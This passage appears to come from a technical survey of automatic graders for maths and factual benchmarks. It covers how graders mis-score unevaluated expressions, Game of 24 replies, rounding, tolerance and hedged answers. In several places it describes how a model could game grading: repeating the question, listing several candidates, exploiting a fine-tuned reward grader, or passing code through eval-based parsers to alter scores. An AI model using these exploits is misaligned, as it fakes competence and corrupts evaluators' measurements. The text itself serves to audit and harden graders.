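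The objection is that the question asked the model to calculate. If a copy of the question counts as an answer, the score no longer shows whether the model can compute. In the *ASyMOB* results, SymPy alone solves 39.2% of the benchmark, including all 100 of the original problems, though Shalyt and colleagues had used computer algebra to check those problems when they chose them. A SymPy-based grader that evaluated every integral and limit in a reply could in principle solve the same problems for a model that only repeated the question.

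Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a milder version in *CompassVerifier*. They asked annotators to explain their verdicts on difficult replies and sorted the explanations into more than 30 recurring causes of grading errors. One cause is that models and software tools usually accept any equivalent formula, even when the task was to simplify an expression and the reply left it unsimplified. A model grader may also do the missing work itself. The prompt in *CoSineVerifier* tells the grading model that it may need to calculate a value to match the reference.

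The hundred-term reply is an invented example. A limited search of the literature found no report of a real model earning credit for an unevaluated sum. The habit might show up in training studies, where rewards would reinforce it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that models learned to exploit one fine-tuned model grader, but that rewards from the other graders stayed close to the verdicts of GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a check. This is only weak evidence that the habit didn't arise, because the researchers asked GPT-4o whether two answers were equivalent, and an unevaluated sum is equivalent to its value. Current models also add small numbers easily, so leaving a sum unfinished would help them little. It would help more with a difficult integral or a product of very large numbers.

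### Contract rules for unfinished answers

Better comparison code can't resolve the disagreement, because it is about what the question was meant to test. The contract has to specify how far the model must carry the calculation, and the prompt has to include that requirement.

The simplest rule is to accept only a number. Before calculating anything, the grader checks that the answer consists of digits with an optional minus sign, and perhaps a decimal point or a single fraction bar. This rule works for competitions such as the AIME, but not for a question whose answer is √2 or 2^100.

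A second possibility is to require a reduced form. This is easy to define for fractions: the numerator and denominator must have no common factor. For other expressions, the contract must specify which of several equally simple forms is required, such as 1/√2 or √2/2. SymPy normally evaluates arithmetic while it builds the tree, so 12/36 becomes 1/3 and the hundred terms become -50 before any later check runs. ModelScope's code requests this evaluation explicitly. A check for reduced form must therefore examine the original text or a tree built with evaluation switched off.

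Contracts can also list the permitted operations. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) gives such a list for HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. One problem defines a constant by an integral, gives its value as about 1.77425, and asks for a closed form, meaning a finite formula made from standard functions. A reply that returned the integral would match the reference to every decimal place. The rules therefore forbid unevaluated integrals, infinite series, limits and numerical approximations presented as exact values. They allow rational and algebraic numbers, constants such as π and e, elementary functions and a set of special functions.

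A language model screens each HorizonMath answer for forbidden operations before a program compares its value with the reference, normally to 20 decimal digits. The prompt shows at most five significant figures of the reference value, which makes it harder for a model to fit a formula to it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even a match to 20 digits doesn't prove that a formula is exact. The screening step can also make errors, because it relies on a language model.

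The table compares the three rules. Its first column assumes that a single fraction counts as a number.

| Answer | Number only | Reduced form | HorizonMath's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| -50 | accept | accept | accept |
| 1 - 2 + ... - 100, written out | reject | reject | accept |
| 12/36 | accept | reject | accept |
| 2^100 | reject | depends on the definition | accept |
| an unevaluated integral | reject | reject | reject |

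HorizonMath's list would allow the hundred-term sum, because the sum is a finite combination of whole numbers. The list was made for research problems where addition is trivial. An arithmetic test needs a narrower list, which might permit a fraction, a root or a power but not a sum of whole numbers.

### Tasks whose answer is an expression

In the Game of 24, the answer is an expression, so the grader must calculate it. The danger is that the grader checks only the expression's value. The table applies a value-only checker to six replies to the puzzle 4, 4, 6, 12.

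| Reply | Value-only checker | Under the rules of the game |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | accepts | wrong: 24 is not one of the numbers |
| 6\*4 | accepts | wrong: leaves out a 4 and the 12 |
| 12+12 | accepts | wrong: uses the 12 twice |
| 4! | accepts if the parser reads factorials, as SymPy's does | wrong: forbidden operation, unused numbers |
| (12-4-4)\*6 | accepts | correct |
| (12-4-4)\*6 = 24 | often fails to parse it | depends on how the contract treats the equals sign |

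The checker accepts up to four wrong replies and may reject a correct one. Even the reply "24", which only repeats the target, gets full marks.

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave puzzles of this kind to people and to three language models to see which of several correct solutions each would choose. They write out a fuller contract, which includes the usual rules about numbers and operators but also allows negative and fractional intermediate results and forbids extra constants and concatenation (joining two numbers into a longer one).

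To enforce the rule about numbers, the grader collects every number in the expression, sorts them and compares the result with the sorted list 4, 4, 6, 12. It has to collect complete numbers rather than individual digits. The reply 24\*(6-4-1) equals 24 and contains the same digits as the puzzle, but it uses 24 and 1, which aren't among the puzzle's numbers.

To enforce the rule about operators, some graders, like the PyTorch one for Countdown, only check that each character is on a permitted list. In Python, however, two permitted characters can form another operator. A double asterisk means a power, and a double slash means division rounded down to a whole number. The reply 6\*4+4//12 uses each of the four numbers once and contains only permitted characters. Python calculates 24 because 4//12 rounds down to 0, but with ordinary division the result would be 24⅓. A grader must therefore check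 the operations in the expression tree, where rounding division and ordinary division are different nodes.

The contract must also specify whether a minus sign may precede a single term. The study's rules refer to "binary" subtraction, which means subtraction between two terms, so a strict reading excludes -(4+4-12)\*6. Many players would consider that a harmless variant of (12-4-4)\*6.

Models often end an expression with "= 24", as people do, and the grader has to handle the equals sign. If it keeps only the right side, it treats (12-4-4)\*6 = 24 as 24 and rejects it for using the wrong number. A checker that does the same but tests only the value would accept 12+4 = 24, or anything else that ends in "= 24". If the grader keeps only the left side, it accepts (12-4-4)\*6 = 25, even though the equation is false. When the reference has no equals sign, ModelScope's grader uses the right side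 of the reply if the left side has at most two characters. This rule is presumably meant for replies such as "x = 24", but the code doesn't check that the left side is a variable, so "12 = 24" also passes when the reference is 24.

A safer rule is to allow at most one equals sign, require the right side to be exactly the target, and apply all the other checks to the left side. This accepts (12-4-4)\*6 = 24 and rejects the version that ends in 25. It also rejects running calculations such as 12-4 = 8-4 = 4\*6 = 24, where the intermediate equalities are false. The prompt must be compatible with the rule. Wang, Insulla and Montanari ask for a line that begins "ANSWER: expression=", so their grader must remove that label before it counts equals signs.

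A grader could instead store every solution in advance. The same study groups solutions that differ only by rearrangement, such as a-(b-c) and a-b+c. A grader could put each reply into a standard form and look it up, but its list would have to be complete. Peng and colleagues print two solutions to 4, 4, 6, 12, which would not be enough, because 12\*4-4\*6 also makes 24 and is not a rearrangement of either.

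### Rounding errors and exact fractions

Computers normally store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have too few binary digits to represent most fractions exactly, including 8/3. The puzzle 3, 3, 8, 8 has the solution 8/(3-8/3), which is exactly 24 because 3-8/3 is 1/3. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the program rounds 8/3, and the relative error grows when it subtracts that value from 3 because the two numbers are close.

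| Step | Floating point | Exact fractions |
|---|---|---|
| 8/3 | 2.6666666666666665 | 8/3 |
| 3 - 8/3 | 0.3333333333333335 | 1/3 |
| 8/(3 - 8/3) | 23.99999999999999 | 24 |

A grader that checks whether the floating-point result equals 24 rejects the correct answer. A small tolerance solves the problem in this game. If the four numbers are no larger than 13, any result is a fraction with a denominator of at most 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197. A wrong result therefore misses 24 by at least 1/2,197, or about 0.0005, so a grader with a tolerance of one billionth won't accept a wrong result. Puzzles with more or larger numbers allow closer misses, so a developer would have to work out a new limit for each variant.

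Exact fractions avoid the calculation because the program stores each result as a whole-number numerator and denominator and never rounds. It must do this from the start, because converting the floating-point value of 8/3 into a fraction preserves the rounding error. Exact fractions cover the game's four operations but not roots, logarithms or constants such as π, so graders for general mathematics still need symbolic comparison or a tolerance.

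### Replies that run as code

The easiest way to calculate an expression in Python is the built-in function `eval`, which runs text as Python code. Given `(12-4-4)*6`, it returns 24. But `eval` also runs other Python expressions, including ones that read or delete files or start other programs. If a grader passes part of a reply to `eval`, whoever wrote the reply can run code with the grader's permissions, and that code could look up the reference answers or change the recorded scores.

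Developers can introduce this flaw without writing eval themselves, because some parsing functions, including SymPy's sympify and parse_expr, call it internally. Security advisories describe the consequences in two tools built on SymPy, neither of them a benchmark grader. OSV's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) concerns LangChain Experimental, an add-on to a popular library for language-model applications. In versions 0.1.17 to 0.3.0, a component for symbolic mathematics passed text to sympify, which let attackers run arbitrary code. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

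The other tool, qwed-mcp, is closer to a grader. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55546* describes one of its functions, which takes a mathematical expression and a claimed result. The function passed both to parse_expr without checking them first. Anyone who could supply either one could run operating-system commands, and SecureLayer7 reports that these ran with full administrator rights inside a Docker container.

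Benchmark graders may have the same weakness. ModelScope's code passes text from the reply to sympify when its LaTeX parser fails. It removes units and formatting first, but this cleaning isn't designed as a security filter. Whether an attack would succeed, and how much damage it could do, depends on where the grader runs. Xin ran every comparison in a separate process with a five-second limit. This protects the rest of an audit from crashes and endless calculations, but the process can still read files unless the operating system prevents it.

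The developers of qwed-mcp fixed the flaw in version 0.2.1 with two changes. They removed Python's built-in functions from the environment in which parse_expr evaluates text, and they added a check that first examines the syntax tree and rejects any operation, name or function not on an allowlist. The second change matters more because it stops unknown code before anything runs and doesn't rely on the restricted environment being impossible to escape.

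A Game of 24 grader can go further and do without eval. Python can build a syntax tree from text without running it, and the grader can then work through the tree itself:

1. Deal with the equals sign, then build the tree, and reject the reply if this fails.
2. Reject the reply if the tree contains anything except whole numbers and the four permitted operations.
3. Collect the numbers and compare them with the puzzle's list.
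4. Calculate the value from the bottom of the tree upwards with exact fractions, and reject any division by zero.
5. Accept the reply if the result is exactly 24.

The list of permitted operations keeps out both hostile code and `6*4+4//12`. For a question that requires a number, the grader can use the same kind of tree but permit fewer operations. The tree for -50 has one number and a minus sign, while the tree for the written-out sum has a hundred numbers and ninety-nine operations, so the grader can reject the sum without calculating it.

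## Audits with rewritten answers whose correct verdict is known

A developer can check a grader for a single number game by hand because it has only a few rules to enforce. A grader for general mathematics must handle far more forms of answer, so its developer needs a systematic way to find the ones it gets wrong. Judging real replies is slow and leaves some doubt about the correct verdicts, even when two language models recheck the rejections, as they did for Xu and colleagues. Another method is to start with a correct answer and change it in a way that has a known effect on the correct verdict.

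### Rewrites that keep or change the meaning

Software developers call this method metamorphic testing, and they use it when they can't easily determine what a program should return. They run the program on two related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, a tester can check that a sine function returns the same value for 0.7 and π - 0.7 without knowing what that value is.

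To test a grader, the tester takes a reference answer such as \frac{1}{2}, written in the typesetting language LaTeX, and rewrites it as \dfrac{1}{2}, which prints the same fraction at a larger size. The grader receives the rewrite as if it were a model's reply and compares it with the original. The meaning hasn't changed, so a rejection is a false rejection. If the tester instead adds 1 to a whole number, the value has changed, so an acceptance is a false acceptance. Neither test requires anyone to label the reply.

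The correct verdict is known only if the rewrite suits the answer. Changing the sign gives a wrong answer for every number except 0, and swapping the numerator and denominator of a fraction leaves 1 and -1 unchanged. Reversing two numbers keeps the answer correct if they are the solutions of an equation, but can make it wrong if they are coordinates. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation of a grading library, describes an option for comparing answers as sets, so that {1,2} matches {2,1}.

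A scorer can also be right to reject a rewrite that keeps the meaning. When the reference is the interval (1,2), Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* rejects the reply 1 < x < 2, although both describe the same numbers. It accepts the interval when the reference is the inequality. According to its documentation, this is deliberate, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn credit by copying the inequality from the question. A tester who rewrote intervals as inequalities would record this safeguard as a defect. Rejecting an equivalent rewrite is therefore a proven error only if the grading contract accepts every form with the same meaning.

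### Xin's audit of four graders

Xin's preprint of September 2026 applies the method to 4,990 reference answers, using 43 rewrites in 14 groups, such as changes to fractions, sets or square roots. Four grader configurations judged the results, producing 307,420 verdicts. Xin started from Hugging Face's published finding that one grader accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. That figure didn't show which forms of answer caused the failures.

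Two of the four are configurations of Math-Verify. Xin calls them mv-latex, which looks for LaTeX formulas, and mv-expr, which looks for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third, strip-string, tidies up two strings and compares them, and the fourth, sympy-cascade, tries numerical and symbolic comparisons.

Individual graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 equivalent pairs, while strip-string and sympy-cascade disagreed on only 0.4% of the pairs that both judged. The table gives some of Xin's examples.

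| Reference | Rewrite | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|
| \frac{1}{2} | the same with a full stop at the end | mv-expr, mv-latex |
| \frac{1}{2} | the same with a newline at the end | mv-expr, mv-latex |
| \frac{1}{2} | \dfrac{1}{2} | mv-expr |
| (a+5)(b+2) | the same with resizable parentheses, \left( and \right) | mv-expr |

The lowest acceptance rate probably belongs to mv-expr. Two graders whose acceptance rates on the same pairs are 41 points apart must disagree on at least 41% of those pairs, and every pairing in Xin's results with that much disagreement includes mv-expr. This makes the range less alarming than it looks, because the 53.8% doesn't describe the library as most people would use it. Hugging Face recommends the plain mode for reference answers that are simple numbers and the LaTeX mode for those in LaTeX. For replies, it generally recommends both together, which is the library's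 default. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, which connects Math-Verify to a framework for language-model agents, passes both modes to the parser. Xin tests each mode alone, which shows what happens when a developer picks the wrong one.

Developers can still end up with a different grader without noticing. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* computes a training reward with Math-Verify if the library is installed and with a string comparison if it isn't. The same training script may therefore reward different replies on different computers.

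### Forms a grader does not claim to handle

Xin's contract table excuses rejections of forms that a grader isn't meant to handle, including the following.

| Kind of rewrite | Grader | Pairs | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreduced fractions | mv-expr | 2,062 | 100.0% |
| Unreduced fractions | strip-string | 2,062 | 100.0% |
| Sets | mv-expr | 634 | 97.5% |
| Sets | strip-string | 634 | 100.0% |
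| \dfrac and similar | mv-expr | 4,146 | 93.8% |
| Delimiters, such as \left( | mv-expr | 1,067 | 87.1% |
| Square roots | mv-expr | 404 | 31.4% |

The excused rejections number about 7,600 for mv-expr alone. It would be unfair to call them defects, because that mode was built for simple numbers. But a model that answers 2/4 loses the mark under strip-string whether or not that grader was meant to handle unreduced fractions. The table separates broken features from missing ones, which helps someone repairing a grader, but someone choosing a grader for a benchmark also needs the excused rejections.

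Xin treats a further set of inputs, including boxed answers, units and percent signs, as a matter of contract, so no verdict on them is right or wrong in advance. The percentages below are acceptance rates.

| Form of the answer | Inputs | mv-expr | mv-latex | strip-string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a box | 19,952 | 8.0% | 75.1% | 0.0% |
| In scientific notation | 326 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| With a unit | 2,782 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
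| After "The answer is" | 9,980 | 28.2% | 39.6% | 48.9% |
| With a percent sign | 20 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The rates in this table depend heavily on how Xin built the test. The suite has almost exactly four boxed inputs for every reference answer, which suggests that it boxes each answer in four ways. A grader that handled three of them and always failed on the fourth would score 75%, very close to mv-latex's 75.1%. If Xin had added a fifth boxed form, the percentage would have changed without any change to the grader.

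### Full stops, newlines and delimiters

For mv-latex, 93.0% of the failures that count as defects came from whitespace and punctuation with no mathematical meaning, chiefly a full stop or a newline at the end. Many developers would expect complicated formulas to be the main problem instead, as Hugging Face did when it blamed LaTeX parsing for its 94%.

The 93.0% is a share of the failures, not a failure rate, so it also depends on how many inputs of each kind the test contains. A tester can add a full stop to all 4,990 reference answers, but the square-root rewrites produced only 404 pairs. If a grader failed on every input of both kinds, the full-stop inputs would account for more than 90% of the failures.

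String-based graders handle these characters easily. A script called *answer extraction* deletes every space and, with one more line, removes trailing full stops, commas and backslashes. Math-Verify must find a formula before cleaning it, and how it finds one depends on the delimiters, the symbols that mark where a formula begins and ends.

*Some wrong cases* (xiaobanni, 2025), a bug report on an early version of Math-Verify, lists 18 pairs of answers, including nine on which the user considers the library's verdict wrong. The strings had no dollar signs around them, and a maintainer replied that the library doesn't parse LaTeX without delimiters, apart from simple fractions and boxes. The user then added dollar signs, tidied up a few of the pairs, and got the expected verdict on seven of the nine. In one of those seven, the library had originally wrongly accepted 1 as a match for 1√19.

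The published examples suggest that Xin put delimiters around the strings given to mv-latex. The configuration accepted (a+5)(b+2) with resizable parentheses, which is neither a simple fraction nor a box, so that string probably had delimiters. Without delimiters, the library would have found no formula in many of the strings, and its rejections would reflect a mistake in the test set-up.

The delimiters could still explain some of the whitespace failures. Hugging Face lists single dollar signs as delimiters for one-line formulas. If the test program added a newline to the answer and then put single dollar signs around it, the formula ran over two lines and the parser may not have recognised it. In an ordinary reply, the newline comes after the closing dollar sign and does no harm. The same is true of the full stop in "The answer is $\frac{1}{2}$."

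This explanation is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test because Xin released the rewrites and a record of each verdict. One could move the added character outside the delimiters, or use double dollar signs, which can enclose several lines. CAMEL-AI has a setting, off by default, that trims whitespace from both ends of an answer and puts double dollar signs around it if it has no delimiters. This setting would remove the newline but leave a full stop inside the formula.

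The contract should also specify whether an answer loses a mark for a full stop inside the formula. Math-Verify has an option for small formatting repairs, including dots. Hugging Face recommends switching it off for training rewards, so that the model learns to write valid LaTeX.

### Inputs without a verdict

Xin counts crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. On the equivalent pairs, sympy-cascade returned a verdict for 27,299 of 31,266 (87.3% coverage), while the other three graders returned one for every pair. Acceptance rates for sympy-cascade therefore leave out 3,967 pairs, which may well be the hardest ones.

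Suppose a grader returns a verdict on only 87.3% of correct answers and accepts 95% of those. If the program around it scores every missing verdict as 0, the grader gives credit to just 83% of correct answers. A second grader that returns a verdict on every correct answer but rejects 17% of them would produce the same score. Xin found in the audit that graders with similar total error failed for opposite reasons. The first grader needs a parser that can read more notations, or a fallback grader, while the second needs better normalisation or comparison.

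A single parser setting can decide whether a grader returns a verdict. SymPy's documentation shows its parser raising a syntax error on "2x" under one group of settings and reading it as 2 times x when one more setting is turned on. If the grader doesn't catch the error, a correct answer of 2x gets no verdict.

CAMEL-AI's code catches such errors and returns one of three outcomes: success, failure or error. It returns "error" when it can't parse the reference or the reply. This prevents the developer from mistaking a parsing problem for a wrong answer, but it also groups replies that contain no answer with replies the parser should have understood. Low coverage on real replies could therefore mean a weak parser or a model that often fails to answer. Xin's test avoids this ambiguity because every input contains an answer.

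The 87.3% doesn't appear to include boxed answers or scientific notation, for which sympy-cascade returned no verdict. A box may not matter if another program extracts its contents first, so a developer should run the audit on the whole grader as well as the comparison code.

### Off-by-one answers and relative tolerance

Xin's clearest false acceptances involve wrong answers made by adding 1 to a whole-number reference answer. The sympy-cascade grader rejected all of these when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more.

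The cause is the grader's tolerance of one part in 10,000, which lets the permitted error grow with the size of the number. In the usual form of such a relative tolerance, the grader accepts a reply if

|reply - reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

If the reference is 10,000, the largest error allowed is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. If the reference is 9,999, the limit is 0.9999, so an answer that is off by 1 fails.

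| Reference | Permitted error | Wrong whole numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.0024 | none |
| 9,999 | 0.9999 | none |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,999 and 10,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200, from 999,900 to 1,000,100 |

The exact threshold depends on the code. Python's isclose function, which ModelScope's grader imports, multiplies the tolerance by the larger of the two numbers. With a reference of 9,999 and a reply of 10,000, the permitted error is 1, so the reply passes, but a reply of 9,998 fails.

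A relative tolerance suits measurements and rounded decimals but not counting problems, where answers are often large and missing a case or counting one twice gives an answer that is off by one. On a benchmark with many answers above 10,000, the tolerance would hide some of these mistakes. It would not affect the AIME, whose answers have at most three digits.

A smaller tolerance only raises the size at which wrong whole numbers start to pass. At one billionth, an answer that is off by 1 passes once the correct value reaches a billion. A better rule is to compare whole numbers exactly and use the tolerance only for decimals, unless the question asks for an approximation.

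Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places has the opposite weakness. CAMEL-AI sets Math-Verify to round decimals to six places by default. If the grader compares the rounded values, 0.0000002 and 0.0000004 both become 0 and match, although one is twice the other. Xin's off-by-one test would not find this error, because the error occurs only with very small numbers.

Some developers want the grader to infer the precision from the answer. The user xiaobanni thought Math-Verify should accept 100/3 when the reference is 33.3. The maintainer considered taking the precision from the number of decimals but decided against it because it could cause false acceptances. For instance, if the grader rounded to the less precise number, 0.33 would match 0.334.

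### From test results to error rates

Each rejected rewrite or accepted off-by-one answer is a specific error that a developer can reproduce and fix. Others can run the same pairs, so the evidence for these errors doesn't depend on how often they occur or on the preprint having a single author. The percentages are harder to interpret because 2,000 of the 4,990 reference answers are synthetic and Xin chose which rewrites to apply.

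Estimating a grader's error rate on real replies requires knowing how often models use each form. Suppose a grader rejects every answer that ends in a full stop. A model that ends 1 in 200 of its correct answers that way loses 0.5% of its marks, and a model that does so 1 time in 10 loses 10%. The audit would show a 100% rejection rate for that form in both cases. A developer could count how often each form appears in a sample of real replies and weight the audit's rates by those counts.

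Xin gives each rate a Wilson interval, a standard range for the uncertainty of a percentage. For 20 acceptances out of 20, as with the percent signs, the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 100%. The interval assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the population of interest. Several rewrites of the same answer tend to pass or fail together, so the 19,952 boxed inputs provide less information than the same number of independent inputs would. The interval also doesn't apply to rewrites that Xin didn't include.

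Nearly all the inputs are bare answers with small changes. The closest to prose are those that begin with "The answer is", and each of the three graders with reported results accepted fewer than half of them. The suite has no worked solutions and no replies that name several candidates or qualify their answer. Adding them would take more than a new rewrite, because "perhaps 72" gives the same number as "72", but whether it still deserves credit depends on the contract.

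## Replies that hedge or give several answers

Suppose the question is how many clips a shop sold, and the reference answer is 72. Whether "perhaps 72" deserves the same credit as "72" depends on whether the reply still commits to an answer. A reply can hedge in at least three ways.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Qualified answer | "Probably 72, but I would check the last box." |
| Several candidates | "It is either 72 or 80." |
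| Contradicted answer | "The shop sold 72 clips. That makes 80 clips sold." |

A reader of the qualified answer knows to use 72. A list of candidates leaves the choice to the reader, and a careless grader will pick the candidate that matches the reference answer. The contradicted answer presents two different numbers as final. It isn't a self-correction, because the first number is never withdrawn.

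### What a list of candidates earns

Some graders look for the reference answer anywhere in the reply. OpenAI's "contains" check works this way, as does any grader that accepts a reply if one of the candidate answers in it matches.

Suppose a model guesses at random on a question with N possible answers. If it names one, its chance of being right is 1/N. If it names k different answers, the chance that the reference is among them is k/N, and the grader gives full credit whenever it is. With four options, naming two raises the expected score from 25% to 50%, and naming all four guarantees full credit. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a reply that lists all thousand always contains the reference.

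Listing several answers also helps when the model has partial knowledge. If it assigns probabilities of 50% and 30% to its two best candidates, naming both raises its expected score from 50% to 80%. Any other candidate with some chance of being right raises it further.

Ordinary replies may not reveal the problem. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared two string rules on 141 short answers to factual questions. Human annotators had judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact matching rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. Checking whether the answer contained the reference rejected only 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. The second rule seems better on this set, but the prompt asked only for a concise answer, which left the models little room to list candidates.

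### Penalties for wrong answers

School examiners have long used negative marking to discourage guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1/(N-1), and leaving the question blank earns 0. A blind guess is right with a chance of 1/N and wrong with a chance of (N-1)/N, so its expected score is

1/N - (N-1)/N × 1/(N-1) = 1/N - 1/N = 0

With four options, the penalty for a wrong answer is a third of a point. Guessing still has a positive expected score if the model can rule out even one wrong option. If three options remain, the expected score is 1/3 - 2/3 × 1/3, or 1/9.

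A developer who wants models to answer only when they are fairly sure needs a larger penalty for wrong answers. If an answer should be worth giving only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty is t/(1-t). Feng and colleagues use this formula to calculate the loss from accepting wrong answers. At a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points. Setting t to 1/N gives the examiners' penalty of 1/(N-1). The general formula also works for free-text questions, where the number of possible answers is unknown.

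Neither penalty helps if the grader still accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, because a model that names all four options is always marked correct and never penalized. The table shows the expected score of a model that picks its candidates at random from four options.

| Scoring rule | 1 named | 2 named | 3 named | 4 named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit if any candidate is right | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
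| The same, but -1/3 if none is right | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 for the right candidate, -1/3 for each wrong one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit divided by the number of candidates | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Credit only for a single answer | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting points for each wrong candidate removes any gain from listing candidates blindly but still rewards partial knowledge. A model that has narrowed the question to two options scores 2/3 by naming both but averages only 1/3 by picking one. If the credit is instead divided among the candidates, the expected score is the average of their chances of being correct, so a model never gains by adding a weaker candidate.

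*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests negative marking and five other scoring schemes from education research on 31 language models, using questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks. One scheme asks models to eliminate options and gives 1/(N-1) for each wrong option eliminated and -1 for eliminating the right one. This is equivalent to the table's penalty for each wrong candidate. A model that names two of four options has in effect eliminated the other two, and it gets the same score under both schemes.

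Negative marking ranked the models much as plain accuracy did, perhaps partly because many models seldom abstained, especially on the two easier benchmarks, ARC and MMLU. GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Cohere's Command-R+ often did. If no model abstains, negative marking can't alter the ranking, because a model with accuracy a then scores (N × a - 1)/(N - 1), which rises whenever a does. Elimination changed the ranking more than rewording the ordinary prompt did.

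Another of the schemes makes the score depend on stated confidence, such as the "probably" in "probably 72". The model labels its answer as low, medium or high confidence. A low-confidence answer scores 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, a medium-confidence answer scores 2 or -2, and a high-confidence answer scores 3 or -6. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected scores are p, 4p - 2 and 9p - 6, so low confidence is best when p is below 2/3, medium between 2/3 and 4/5, and high above 4/5. Ordinary grading gives "probably 72" and "certainly 72" the same score, so a model loses nothing by misstating its confidence.

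To apply such a scheme to free text, a grader would have to translate words into numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small language model to do this from human ratings between 0 and 100. Its mean squared error was 50.68, or a typical error of about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when they asked it for a score. But the test set covers the easier cases, because they collected five ratings for each of 10,000 expressions and kept only the 1,622 with at least three ratings close to the average for their confidence level. People who interpret "I have the impression he was 20" differently would also disagree about its score.

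### Grading instructions for the same reply

Model graders follow written instructions, which differ on hedging. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, has a grading prompt with three verdicts: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The prompt's wording, which Tao and colleagues reprint and used with GPT-5-mini, permits hedging and guessing if the reply contains the whole reference answer and nothing incorrect or contradictory.

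The prompt illustrates this with the names of Barack Obama's children. "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is graded correct. A reply that lists Malia and Sasha, Malia and Jackie, and Joey and Malia as possibilities is incorrect, although it contains the right pair. A reply that names Malia but leaves the other child as unknown counts as not attempted, since it is incomplete but contains no error. A wrong answer is still incorrect when it is hedged, as in "It's possible you may mean Betsy and Olivia."

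*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a much looser prompt. It tells the grader to mark a reply correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the correct answer, and to ignore any explanation or linguistic cues. Yeh and Tao worked on both papers, so the difference probably reflects the study's purpose more than a disagreement about hedging. The 2026 study rewrites replies to sound more or less confident, and its correctness labels would be useless if they changed with the tone. Ignoring linguistic cues is sensible for a qualified answer. But "either 72 or 80" covers 72 in the ordinary sense, and a grader that ignores "either" and "or" has no evidence that the model didn't choose.

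### Separate labels and partial scores

Some graders treat a list of candidates as a category of its own. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, needed to grade short answers from a model they had trained on questions that combine several facts. They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the question, the reference and the answer, and asked for one of four labels:

- correct, for the reference answer or an equivalent, possibly with extra detail;
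- partial, for an incomplete answer or one that is too broad or too narrow;
- hedged, for several different candidates of which one matches;
- wrong, for anything else.

Only the first label earns credit, so a reply that lists several answers scores the same as a wrong one. The model's answers had grown longer during training, and the separate label for hedged answers let Gan and colleagues check whether the model was making several guesses per question. The grader labelled at most 0.7% of answers as hedged under any of the rewards they tried, so the extra words were mostly harmless details such as the year of a film.

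Gan and colleagues tested the grader in three ways. It marked as correct all 9,144 answers that exactly matched the reference, and marked as wrong all 499 answers that they had moved to a different question. They also had it grade 500 pairs again with a reworded instruction that put the answer before the question. It gave the same label to 97.4% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.95), and agreed with its first grading on whether the answer was correct for 98.0%.

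These figures are weak evidence about how the grader handles hedged replies. The 39,000 graded answers contained 13,294 distinct question-answer pairs. Even if every hedged answer was distinct, a random sample of 500 pairs would include only about ten of them. The grader could therefore have confused "hedged" with "wrong" every time and still agreed with itself on about 98% of the sample. That mistake wouldn't affect the score, unlike confusing "hedged" with "correct".

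Feng and colleagues' grader, FactForm, gives partial scores. A language model fills in a form with fixed options, and a program calculates the score. The first field records whether the reply commits to no answer, one answer or several. A reply that expresses doubt and then names one candidate counts as a single answer. Only single answers are compared with the reference and, if they don't match it, with a note of facts from Wikipedia. A reply that offers several candidates gets 0.25. A single answer that also says something false about what the question asks loses three quarters of its score.

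The final score is 90% of this result plus 10% of the model's own estimate of how likely a fact-checker would be to accept the answer. The table leaves out that 10%. Its entries show what the four graders' instructions imply for replies about the capital of Spain, and a real model might grade those replies differently.

| Reply | SimpleQA wording | Yeh and colleagues | Gan and colleagues | FactForm |
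|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Madrid | correct | correct | correct | 1 |
| Either Madrid or Barcelona | incorrect | correct, read literally | hedged | 0.25 |
| It is Madrid. It is Barcelona. | incorrect | unclear | hedged or wrong | 0.25 |
| Either Barcelona or Seville | incorrect | incorrect | wrong | 0.25 |
| Barcelona | incorrect | incorrect | wrong | 0 |
| I don't know | not attempted | not attempted | wrong | 0 |

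FactForm scores "Either Barcelona or Seville" higher than "Barcelona" because it never checks whether a list contains the right answer. A model would score higher by naming two candidates whenever its best one had less than about a 25% chance of being right. Two blind guesses would still earn 0.25 on a question with a thousand possible answers.

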